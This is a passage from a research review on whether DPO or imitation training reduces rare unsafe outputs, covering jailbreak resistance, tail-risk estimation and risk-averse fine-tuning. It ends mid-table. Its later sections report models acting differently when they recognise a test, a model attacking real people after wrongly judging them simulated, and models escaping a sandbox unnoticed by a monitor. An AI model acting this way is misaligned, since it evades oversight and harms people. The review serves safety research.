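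DPO's results may have a less favorable explanation. On nearly every measure in the table, the DPO models scored about the same as the model before any training. When asked what *dahu* (a food made from millet) is, the untrained model and both DPO models answered mostly in Chinese, while the SFT models answered incorrectly but in Hausa. DPO may have undone most of the SFT, or little of the SFT may have carried over into the DPO models. Either would lower the refusal rate without teaching the model when to refuse.

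The study also can't show whether DPO made harmful answers rarer, because all five models scored 100% on safety, including the untrained one. The judge counted any reply without harmful content as safe. When someone asked how to steal candles from a shop, the untrained model rambled about the shop and neither refused nor helped. Lemofouet and colleagues warn that a model can seem safe because it writes the language too badly to give harmful help.

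The extra 7,000 machine-translated examples helped SFT but not DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute this to the preference pairs, which contrasted two safe answers of different quality and so contained little information about the line between safe and unsafe answers. Razin and colleagues had found a worse result when most pairs consisted of two refusals, with DPO making refusals less common.

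### Harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets

The strongest result in favor of DPO comes from a comparison of safety on new kinds of prompts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) started from LLaMA-7B after SFT on general instructions, then applied several preference methods using a mixture of general and safety data. Each safety pair contained one safe answer and one unsafe answer.

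Besides DPO and KTO, the tests covered PPO, a reinforcement learning method common in RLHF, and ORPO, which combines a contrastive loss with an SFT term. They also included a method that sampled 16 answers from the SFT model and used the reward model from PPO training to choose the best. A language model judged how often each method gave a harmful answer to a harmful request. The safety training data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the models had not trained on the other two datasets.

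| | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| SFT, best of 16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

These figures are for a temperature of 1.0. DPO wrongly refused at most 2.2% of the time, so its low rates didn't come from refusing everything. The judge's safety verdicts agreed with people's in 98.4% of cases, which makes it fairly trustworthy here.

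The gap between SFT and DPO is weak evidence about the two losses, however, because the SFT model never saw the safety data. A fair test would have fine-tuned it on the safe answers to the same prompts. The comparison between DPO and ORPO is more informative, since both used the safety pairs. Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO generalized poorly because of its SFT term. That would fit the part of the claim about the lower tail, but ORPO also had a different contrastive loss and a learning rate eight times as high as DPO's.

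On DataAdvisor, the SFT model answered safely 8.7% of the time, and choosing the best of 16 answers raised this to only 26%. If every prompt had the same 8.7% chance of a safe answer, 16 samples would include at least one safe answer for 77% of prompts. Either the model gave its safe answers mostly to certain prompts, or the reward model often passed over a safe answer.

DPO's rates hardly changed when the temperature fell to 0.1. The DPO model gave harmful answers to 12.6% of BeaverTails requests at the lower temperature and 11.0% at the higher one, so its remaining failures don't seem to come mainly from randomness in sampling. The study doesn't report how often each prompt produced a harmful answer, so it can't show how high that rate was for the worst prompts.

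All the preference methods except ORPO also made answers to the same prompt more alike in meaning than SFT did, measured across 16 answers. Less variety could mean fewer excellent answers, fewer terrible ones or both. On general instructions outside the training data, DPO and KTO were the most factually accurate and SFT was the weakest, but DPO's answers were often too long.

### Ten versions of one instruction

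A model can also fail because a user words a request slightly differently. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures this using 541 instructions from IFEval and nine variants of each. Some variants reword the request, while others add a harmless extra condition or change a detail, such as asking for "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400". The paper's metric, reliable@10, is the share of instructions for which a model passes all ten versions.

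Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passed 92.1% of the original instructions but only 71.0% of the groups of ten. When the researchers ran the original prompts repeatedly with random sampling, 85.6% passed every time. Small changes in wording therefore caused more inconsistency than random sampling did, and a worst-of-n test that repeats a single prompt would miss most of that inconsistency.

Imitation through SFT improved this kind of reliability, the worst result across related prompts, when the training examples resembled the test. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on variants of IFEval prompts, with answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that had passed the checks. The trained model's reliable@10 rose steadily and exceeded 45% after 200 training steps. Training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, slightly lowered reliable@10.

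Sampling several answers to each version helped even more. Dong and colleagues counted a version as passed if any of its answers passed. The small Qwen3-4B scored higher with three answers per version than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did with one. A program could pick out the good answers, so the upper tail for each prompt improved the lower tail across prompts. Most open-ended tasks have no such program, so a user would have to rely on a judge that makes mistakes.

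### Gains from weak chosen answers

The studies above compare whole training methods, so they don't show whether DPO's benefit comes mainly from good chosen answers or from bad rejected ones. If DPO works by making bad answers less likely, the chosen answers needn't be especially good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn from pairs in which even the chosen answer is no better than its own. They removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models about as strong as Llama 3 or stronger, then trained two Llama 3 models on the rest. SFT used only the chosen answers, and DPO used the pairs.

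| Average over eight benchmarks | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT made both models worse, as expected when a model imitates a weaker one. DPO on the same data improved them a little. A second experiment used the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers as chosen and the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as rejected. DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, although no pair contained an answer from a stronger model. Swapping chosen and rejected lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain therefore depended on the order within the pairs and was not a general effect of further training.

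A simpler test shows how far DPO can go beyond its examples. Geng and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on answers with different numbers of bold section headings. The model normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
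| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

DPO pushed the model toward more headings, the preferred direction, far past anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. Anyone reading these answers would put them in the lower tail of quality, although a metric that rewarded headings would show a huge gain in the upper tail, made without a single good example to imitate. A preference pair gives the direction of change but not how far to go, and in DPO only $\beta$ and the amount of training limit how far the model moves.

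### Why the difference between two weak answers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their result for a simple classifier. The model is a list of weights $\theta$, and it labels an input $x$ as 1 if the inner product of $\theta$ and $x$ is positive and as 0 otherwise. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and the ideal weights. A stronger teacher supplies the chosen label $y_c$ for each input, and a weaker teacher supplies the rejected label $y_r$. With a simplified preference loss, which is the rejected label's log-probability minus the chosen label's, the gradient is

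$$\nabla_\theta L = -(y_c - y_r)\,x$$

Inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect, so mistakes that both teachers make cancel out. For normally distributed inputs, the average training step moves the student in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the weights of the two teachers.

Suppose the ideal weights are (1, 0, 0) and the student has (0.8, 0.6, 0), which gives an accuracy of 80%. The stronger teacher has (0.6, 0, 0.8), with 70% accuracy, and the weaker one has (0.3, 0, 0.95), with 60%. Subtracting the weaker teacher's weights from the stronger teacher's leaves roughly (0.3, 0, −0.15), which points mostly toward the ideal. Adding this difference to the student's weights gives (1.1, 0.6, −0.15) and raises the student's accuracy to 84%. Imitating the stronger teacher perfectly would have lowered it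 to 70%.

The method fails if the difference between the teachers points along the student's mistakes. Geng and colleagues show that this is unlikely in models with many weights. If the student and teachers are as accurate as in the example, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs would help once the model has more than 2,000 weights. The proof assumes that the teachers' errors point in random directions, but language models trained on similar texts may share errors. The theorem therefore explains how such gains are possible but does not guarantee them for DPO.

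### Chosen quality against the size of the gap

Geng and colleagues applied the idea to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had completed SFT. The standard recipe for the next step, DPO, takes answers from a pool that includes models with about 70 billion parameters and uses GPT-4o to grade the answers. DPO on that data raised the model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0. DPO on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model paired with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised it to 63.4, without a grader. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers 4.44 out of 5 in the standard data and 3.98 in the Qwen data.

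To find out what made a pair useful, they built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models, and always treated the larger model's answer as the chosen one. The trained model's score rose with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then leveled off. Chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, much weaker than Tülu, helped less than others. Once the chosen answers came from a model about as good as Tülu, better answers added little.

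SFT, by contrast, improved Tülu only when the examples came from a stronger model, and improved it more as the examples got better. But DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model improved Tülu more than SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model. This comparison somewhat favors DPO, because Tülu had already been through SFT on strong answers and because Geng and colleagues plotted the best DPO result for each source of chosen answers.

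By contrast, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* treats the quality of the chosen answers as the limiting factor. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also finds that frequent high-quality answers strengthen DPO's training signal and speed up learning.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Both *What Matters in Data for DPO?* and Geng and colleagues find that making the rejected answers worse stops helping once the gap between chosen and rejected answers is large enough. An experiment that improves only the chosen answers also widens this gap, so some of the benefit credited to better answers may come from the wider gap. Improving the chosen answers should help most when they are still worse than the model's own, or when the model can't yet produce good answers by itself. Tülu had already learned from strong examples, so it may have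 needed only a signal about which kind of answer was better.

Whether training helps can depend on the rejected answers. When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answers, rejected answers from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made Tülu worse, while those from smaller models improved it. In the harmful cases, Geng and colleagues saw the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fall. They suspect that the training made good behavior less likely, since even the rejected answers were much better than Tülu's own. For training to help, the chosen answer has to be good enough and the rejected one clearly worse.

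*Olmo 3* used the approach at a larger scale. DPO again helped, and SFT on the chosen answers made the model worse. DPO's advantage also lasted through reinforcement learning. After the same training, the model that started from DPO was never worse than the one that started from SFT, though the gap nearly closed on the AIME 2025 contest. The DPO model solved more AIME problems at least once in several attempts despite having lower entropy, so a narrower distribution doesn't necessarily have a worse upper tail.

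The AIME result is the only one here that separates the upper tail from the average. Geng and colleagues report only benchmark averages, so their gains could come from fewer blunders, more excellent answers or both. Their results still count against one explanation for the tail claim, which is that a model needs excellent examples to give better answers than before.

### Better on average, easier to jailbreak

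The pairs that improved Tülu's average score also made some of its worst behavior more common. Geng and colleagues tested whether the trained models still refused openly unsafe requests and whether they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Higher scores are better in every column.

| | Average over 11 benchmarks | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks |
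|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| DPO, Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| DPO, Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| DPO, standard Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| DPO, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |

The more a dataset improved the benchmark average, the more it weakened resistance to jailbreaks. With the best-performing dataset, jailbreaks succeeded about 25% of the time, compared with 10% before DPO. Refusals of openly unsafe requests barely changed, so a test with only those requests would have missed the problem.

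Geng and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the largest drop. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote the chosen answers was easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion-parameter one that wrote the rejected answers, so the pairs favored the less safe model. But the larger Llama model was harder to jailbreak than the smaller one, and training on their answers still cut Tülu's score from 90.1 to 82.0. The researchers suspect the cause is the prompts, which were the same in all four datasets and may have given the models few chances to show a difference in safety.

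Janiak and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Their DPO model became much safer, even on unfamiliar prompts. The two studies used different models and tests, but the contrast suggests that DPO reduces the kinds of failure its training pairs cover. It may leave other failures unchanged, or make them more common, while the average score goes up.

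## What tail results say about rare unsafe answers

Most of the experiments on open-ended answers drew at most 16 answers per prompt. A deployed model may answer similar prompts millions of times, so preventing rare unsafe behavior depends on failures that small samples almost never contain. By the same formula as pass@k, a model that fails on a prompt with probability $p$ will fail at least once in $N$ independent answers with probability

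$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

| Failure rate | Chance of a failure in 8 answers | In 10,000 answers | In 1 million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| One in a million | 0.0008% | 1% | 63% |

Training that cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% would clearly improve a worst-of-8 score. Over 10,000 answers, it would also reduce the expected number of failures from 100 to 10, which is a real gain if each failure does limited harm. But at least one failure would still be almost certain, so the training offers little protection when even one is unacceptable.

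Eight good answers are also weak evidence that the failure rate is low. A model that failed 31% of the time would still produce eight good answers in a row about 5% of the time. An evaluator needs about 3,000 answers without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% with the usual 95% confidence, and about 3 million to rule out a rate of one in a million.

Using more prompts helps detect rare failures, but averaging the scores can hide them. With 1,000 prompts and eight answers to each, a 0.1% failure rate would produce about eight failures among the 8,000 answers. If each failure lowered its prompt's worst-of-8 score by six points, the average over all prompts would fall by only about 0.05 points. Counting failures directly would make better use of the same answers.

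Worst-of-8 can even improve while dangerous answers become more common. Suppose that dangerous answers score 0, poor ones 3 and all others 7, and that training has this effect:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Poor answers | 10% | 1% |
| Dangerous answers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected worst of eight | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Chance of a dangerous answer in 10,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% |

Even if DPO reliably improved worst-of-8 more than imitation did, that result alone wouldn't show which method makes the rarest failures less likely.

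### Why training shrinks bad behavior without eliminating it

In the exact solution of the objective behind DPO, training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. This factor is never zero when the reward $r$ is finite, so every answer that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. Huang's unfinished note, *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model*, develops this point by treating the reference model as a mixture of an aligned and an unaligned distribution. The argument doesn't need the Bradley-Terry preference model that DPO assumes, so it covers any method that reaches the same optimum.

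In the simplest case, every bad answer has a reward lower than every good answer's by the same amount $g$. If the share of bad answers is $b$ before training and $b'$ afterwards, then

$$\frac{b'}{1-b'} = \frac{b}{1-b}\; e^{-g/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and 10% bad answers at the start, a gap of 0.5 leaves about one bad answer in 1,300, and a gap of 1 leaves about one in 200,000. Saying only that these rates are above zero is a weak statement, because a rate above zero can still be too low to matter in any deployment. The rate is also above zero under imitation, because converting logits into probabilities never gives exactly zero.

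The unaligned share can grow even when the reward is positively correlated with an answer's probability under the aligned distribution and negatively correlated with its probability under the unaligned one, although Huang also states that it always shrinks under these conditions. Suppose there are four equally likely answers, two good ones with a reward of 2 each and two bad ones with rewards of 0 and 3. These rewards meet Huang's conditions, but with $\beta = 1$ the optimum raises the share of bad answers from 50% to 59%, because exponential weighting greatly increases the probability of the bad answer with a reward of 3. A single harmful answer whose reward is too high can therefore make the lower tail worse, even if good answers have higher rewards on average.

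The formula for the bad share also shows how a prompt can undo the training. With a gap of 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, training divides the odds of a bad answer by about 150. If a prompt makes the reference model answer badly 99.9% of the time, the trained model will still answer badly 87% of the time.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a more general result about such prompts. They write the model's distribution over text as

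$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

where $P_-$ is a badly behaved component with weight $\alpha$ and $P_+$ is a well-behaved one. A behavior score runs from −1 to +1. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- After any prompt, the average score of $P_-$ is at most some negative number $\gamma$.
- Text from $P_-$ is recognizable. Each further sentence that $P_-$ writes has, on average, a log-probability under $P_-$ that exceeds its log-probability under $P_+$ by more than $d$.

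Under these assumptions, some prompt lowers the whole model's average score to below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, for any small $\varepsilon$, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which component is generating the text. Each sentence in the style of $P_-$ multiplies the odds of $P_-$ by roughly $e^d$, until that component dominates. With $d = 5$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a bad component whose weight is one in a billion, the formula gives a prompt length of 4.9 sentences. Making the component a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. Sampling 16 answers and returning the best-behaved one adds about half a sentence.

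Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. No one can extract the real components of a language model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its sentences as the prompt. The fitted formula predicted that about three sentences would be enough to make the chat model behave badly, which was close to the observed number. They estimated that $d$ was five times larger for the chat model than for the model before chat training. They conjecture that preference training may therefore make bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt.

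The argument depends most on the first assumption. A model that kept refusing after pages of harmful text would contain no component that behaves badly after every prompt and becomes more likely with each bad sentence, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Training that makes bad answers rare on ordinary prompts doesn't by itself make a model refuse that persistently. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between training methods, so it isn't a reason to prefer either DPO or imitation.

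### Asking the same question thousands of times

Experiments confirm that safety-trained models still have many rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five models on 313 openly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. It compared one answer at temperature 0 with 10,000 answers at temperature 1.

| | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | At least one in 10,000 attempts |
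|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second and third models would look equally safe in a small test. With fewer than 1,000 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but with more answers the order reversed. Comparing DPO and SFT with a few samples per prompt could therefore make the method with more rare failures look safer.

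Judge error matters more with so many samples. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. If the judge made false alarms equally often for every model, Olmo's result implies that they could account for at most about 18% of requests, far below the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) found that both the number and the variety of a model's answers affect whether an unsafe one appears. The study tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 prompts from each of four safety benchmarks. The share of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose steadily as the number of answers per prompt grew. With that number fixed at 64, the share also rose when the temperature was higher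 or when sampling included a larger set of unlikely tokens.

The first result is partly arithmetic, because the number of failures found can't fall as attempts are added. The other two results show that sampling settings change the lower tail without any training. Lower temperatures and a narrower choice of tokens can suppress rare unsafe answers, and a user who controls those settings can bring those answers back. A failure at a high temperature doesn't show how often the model would fail at its normal setting.

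Hajra and colleagues also developed a search for answers that differ in meaning. It found unsafe answers to about as many prompts as large-scale random sampling did, using 8% to 29% of the compute. When the number of answers was limited, it beat random sampling and another diversity method by 26% to 40% on average. When Llama-2-13B-Chat generated 1,024 answers to each of three prompts, most unsafe answers formed groups separate from the refusals. Random sampling therefore mostly produces near-identical refusals.

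The variety of the failures also affected later training. After safety training that used unsafe answers from the new search as negative examples, attacks still succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% when the unsafe answers came from random sampling and 41% when they came from the other diversity method. Negative examples that cover more kinds of failure seem to remove more of the lower tail.

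### Estimating rates too low to observe

When failures are too rare to count, researchers can make them more common in a controlled way and correct for it afterwards. This technique, importance sampling, draws answers from a second model $q$ that fails more often than the target model $\pi$. If $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the target's failure rate is

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, h(y)\right]$$

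If the target model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the second model gives it half the time, each appearance in the second model's output counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the average is the correct one in 10,000.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a modified version of the target as the second model. The researchers compared the target's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added the average difference to its activity as it generated answers, which made unsafe answers more likely. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000.

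The method needs access to the model's weights. If the altered model rarely produces the kinds of harm that the target does, most estimates from a limited sample will be too low. Brute-force sampling with 10,000 answers can't check rates far below one in 10,000, so the lowest estimates are the least certain.

Rarity across prompts calls for a different approach. Jones and colleagues forecast the failure probability of the riskiest prompt in a large deployment from the riskiest prompts in a small test. They give each prompt's failure probability $p(x)$ a score

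$$\psi = -\log\bigl(-\log p(x)\bigr)$$

and assume that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ falls along a straight line as $\psi$ rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have failure probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method predicts that it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then fail about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

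Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

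Those results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for telltale keywords. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

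The method has a clear advantage over worst-of-n because it can forecast failures that never appeared in the test. But it relies on only ten prompts, so a few unusual ones can change the result. In the experiments, the deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, far short of the gap between a typical test and billions of daily queries.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied even rarer events in much smaller models, with one, two or four layers. They generated random prompts from eight simple recipes, such as strings of English words or Python code, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's most likely output. The true rates ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They measured these rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per recipe, but allowed each estimation method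 only about 65,000 runs.

One approach, importance sampling, searched for prompts that made the rare token more likely. The other, activation extrapolation, modeled the network's internal activity on ordinary prompts, so it needed no examples of the rare event. Its best version split that activity into two parts, treated them as independent, and combined every first part with every second part, which turned about 65,000 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

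Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the method that recombined activity. A simpler extrapolation method was barely better than guessing the same number every time, and plain sampling could do only about as well as that constant guess at these rates. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to tokens whose true rates they knew. A developer estimating a truly unknown risk would have no known rates to fit, so the results probably overstate how accurate all the methods would be in practice.

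Wu and Hilton still see a role for extrapolation, because importance sampling fails if no one can find a prompt that triggers the event. Their experiments involved single tokens, but dangerous behavior usually unfolds over a long answer or series of actions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same setting and range of probabilities, and also works with internal activity.

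### Users who choose their prompts

All these estimates describe a particular set of prompts, and users may send prompts outside that set. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, another model reworded each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around refusals. The rewordings often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

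Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%. A user would need to make the original request about 745,000 times for an even chance of a harmful answer, but four attempts with the riskiest rewording would be enough. The exact ratio between the two rates is uncertain because the lower one is hard to estimate, but a worst-of-8 test on the original request would have been very unlikely to reveal this risk.

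Someone who wants a harmful answer can try many wordings and keep the one that works best, so the highest failure rate they can find matters more than the average over prompts. In the earlier experiment with dangerous substances, an automated system wrote the prompts without adapting them to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, but they note that attackers may adjust their prompts in response to the model.

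The researchers who reworded the requests also predicted the highest failure rate among unseen prompts. If a share $F(\tau)$ of test prompts has a failure rate of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. Estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted the results for the other 70% well. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same requests would appear in both groups, which made this an easier test than predicting the effect of a new kind of request.

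If preference pairs cover only familiar wordings, a model may do very well on a tail metric that uses similar prompts and still fail on prompts worded differently. Sampling more answers to the test prompts won't reveal these failures, because it only makes the estimate for those prompts more precise.

### Models that recognize tests

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. AISI found that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether they are monitored, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网科技 about the findings.

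Anthropic ran an automated audit of its own models in which an investigator with access to a model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that it had in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

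The possible error in a measured failure rate depends on how often the model recognizes a test. Suppose it fails 1% of the time in real use but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 43% of tests, the measured rate is 0.57%, which is fairly close. If it recognizes 99.9% of them, the measured rate is 0.001%, a thousand times too low. More samples, importance sampling or extrapolation would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Training could distort a tail metric in the same way if it taught the model to avoid failures only in situations that resemble tests.

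Awareness of a test can also make behavior worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

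Tail metrics also miss failures that the judge doesn't detect. AISI tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting only the escapes that the monitor caught would have missed all of these. The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. AISI also tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

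Wu and Hilton suggest one way to address the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested. An evaluator could define a distribution that gives at least a tiny probability to any prompt the model might receive in use, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on prompts drawn from it. The evaluator would have to define catastrophe strictly enough that the model could not meet the definition by accident. Activation extrapolation could in principle detect a risk without finding a prompt that triggers it.

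## Training methods aimed at the worst answers

DPO gives a rude rejected answer and a deadly one the same label, and SFT data contains no bad answers. Neither loss gives extra weight to rare, very harmful answers. Other training methods do, by focusing on the worst fraction of answers, limiting harm, or comparing whole distributions of scores.

### Training on the worst fraction

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, start from RLHF and replace the average reward with CVaR, the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$. Suppose a batch holds $B$ answers with rewards $R_i$, and $\hat q$ is the reward at the upper edge of the worst fraction. Apart from a correction for the sampling method, a standard estimate of the gradient is

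$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha B}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

If eight answers score 1, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9, and $\alpha$ is one half, the edge $\hat q$ is 6. The answers that scored 1 and 4 get weights of −5 and −2, and the others get zero, so in this form CVaR training only makes bad answers less likely.

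Chaudhary and colleagues use a simpler algorithm:

1. Run SFT on positive or non-toxic text.
2. Sample an answer to each prompt in a batch and score it with a reward model.
3. Keep the lowest-scoring answers and update the model on them with PPO, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model.
4. Repeat, keeping the whole batch at first and then gradually reducing the share to $\alpha$.

The gradual start matters because a batch of the worst answers contains few examples of a good reply to a hostile prompt.

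They trained GPT-2, an early model with 117 million parameters, to continue movie reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the worst prompts in each test set, and higher is better.

| | Movie reviews | Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| SFT | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
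| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

SFT barely helped on the first two tasks and made results worse on the third. Its examples paired positive prompts with positive continuations, so they didn't cover the hostile prompts on which the model did worst. Ordinary RLHF produced most of the improvement, and concentrating on the worst answers improved results further. These results support the part of the tail claim about the lower tail, but only when that tail is measured across prompts. The algorithm picks low scores from the whole batch, so it mostly picks answers to hard prompts rather than unusually bad answers to easy ones.

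Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward over 5,000 test prompts from 1.57 to 1.76. But perplexity was higher after risk-averse RLHF than after RLHF (47.4 versus 44.3), meaning the model gave human-written text less probability.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* applies CVaR to several answers to the same prompt, which is the tail that the tail claim concerns. It uses another way to write CVaR:

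$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_\eta \Bigl\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\eta - R,\, 0)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

The best threshold $\eta$ is the $\alpha$ quantile, and the second term measures how far answers fall short of it. In each round, the algorithm draws a batch of prompts and a value of $\alpha$ for each, samples several answers per prompt, and updates the language model and a small network that predicts $\eta$. Because $\alpha$ is an input to the model, an operator can change the level of caution without retraining.

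The next table compares this adjustable model with versions trained for a single $\alpha$ with Chaudhary and colleagues' method. All are based on Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. Scores measure harmlessness on a safety dataset.

| | Average of worst 20% | Average of worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
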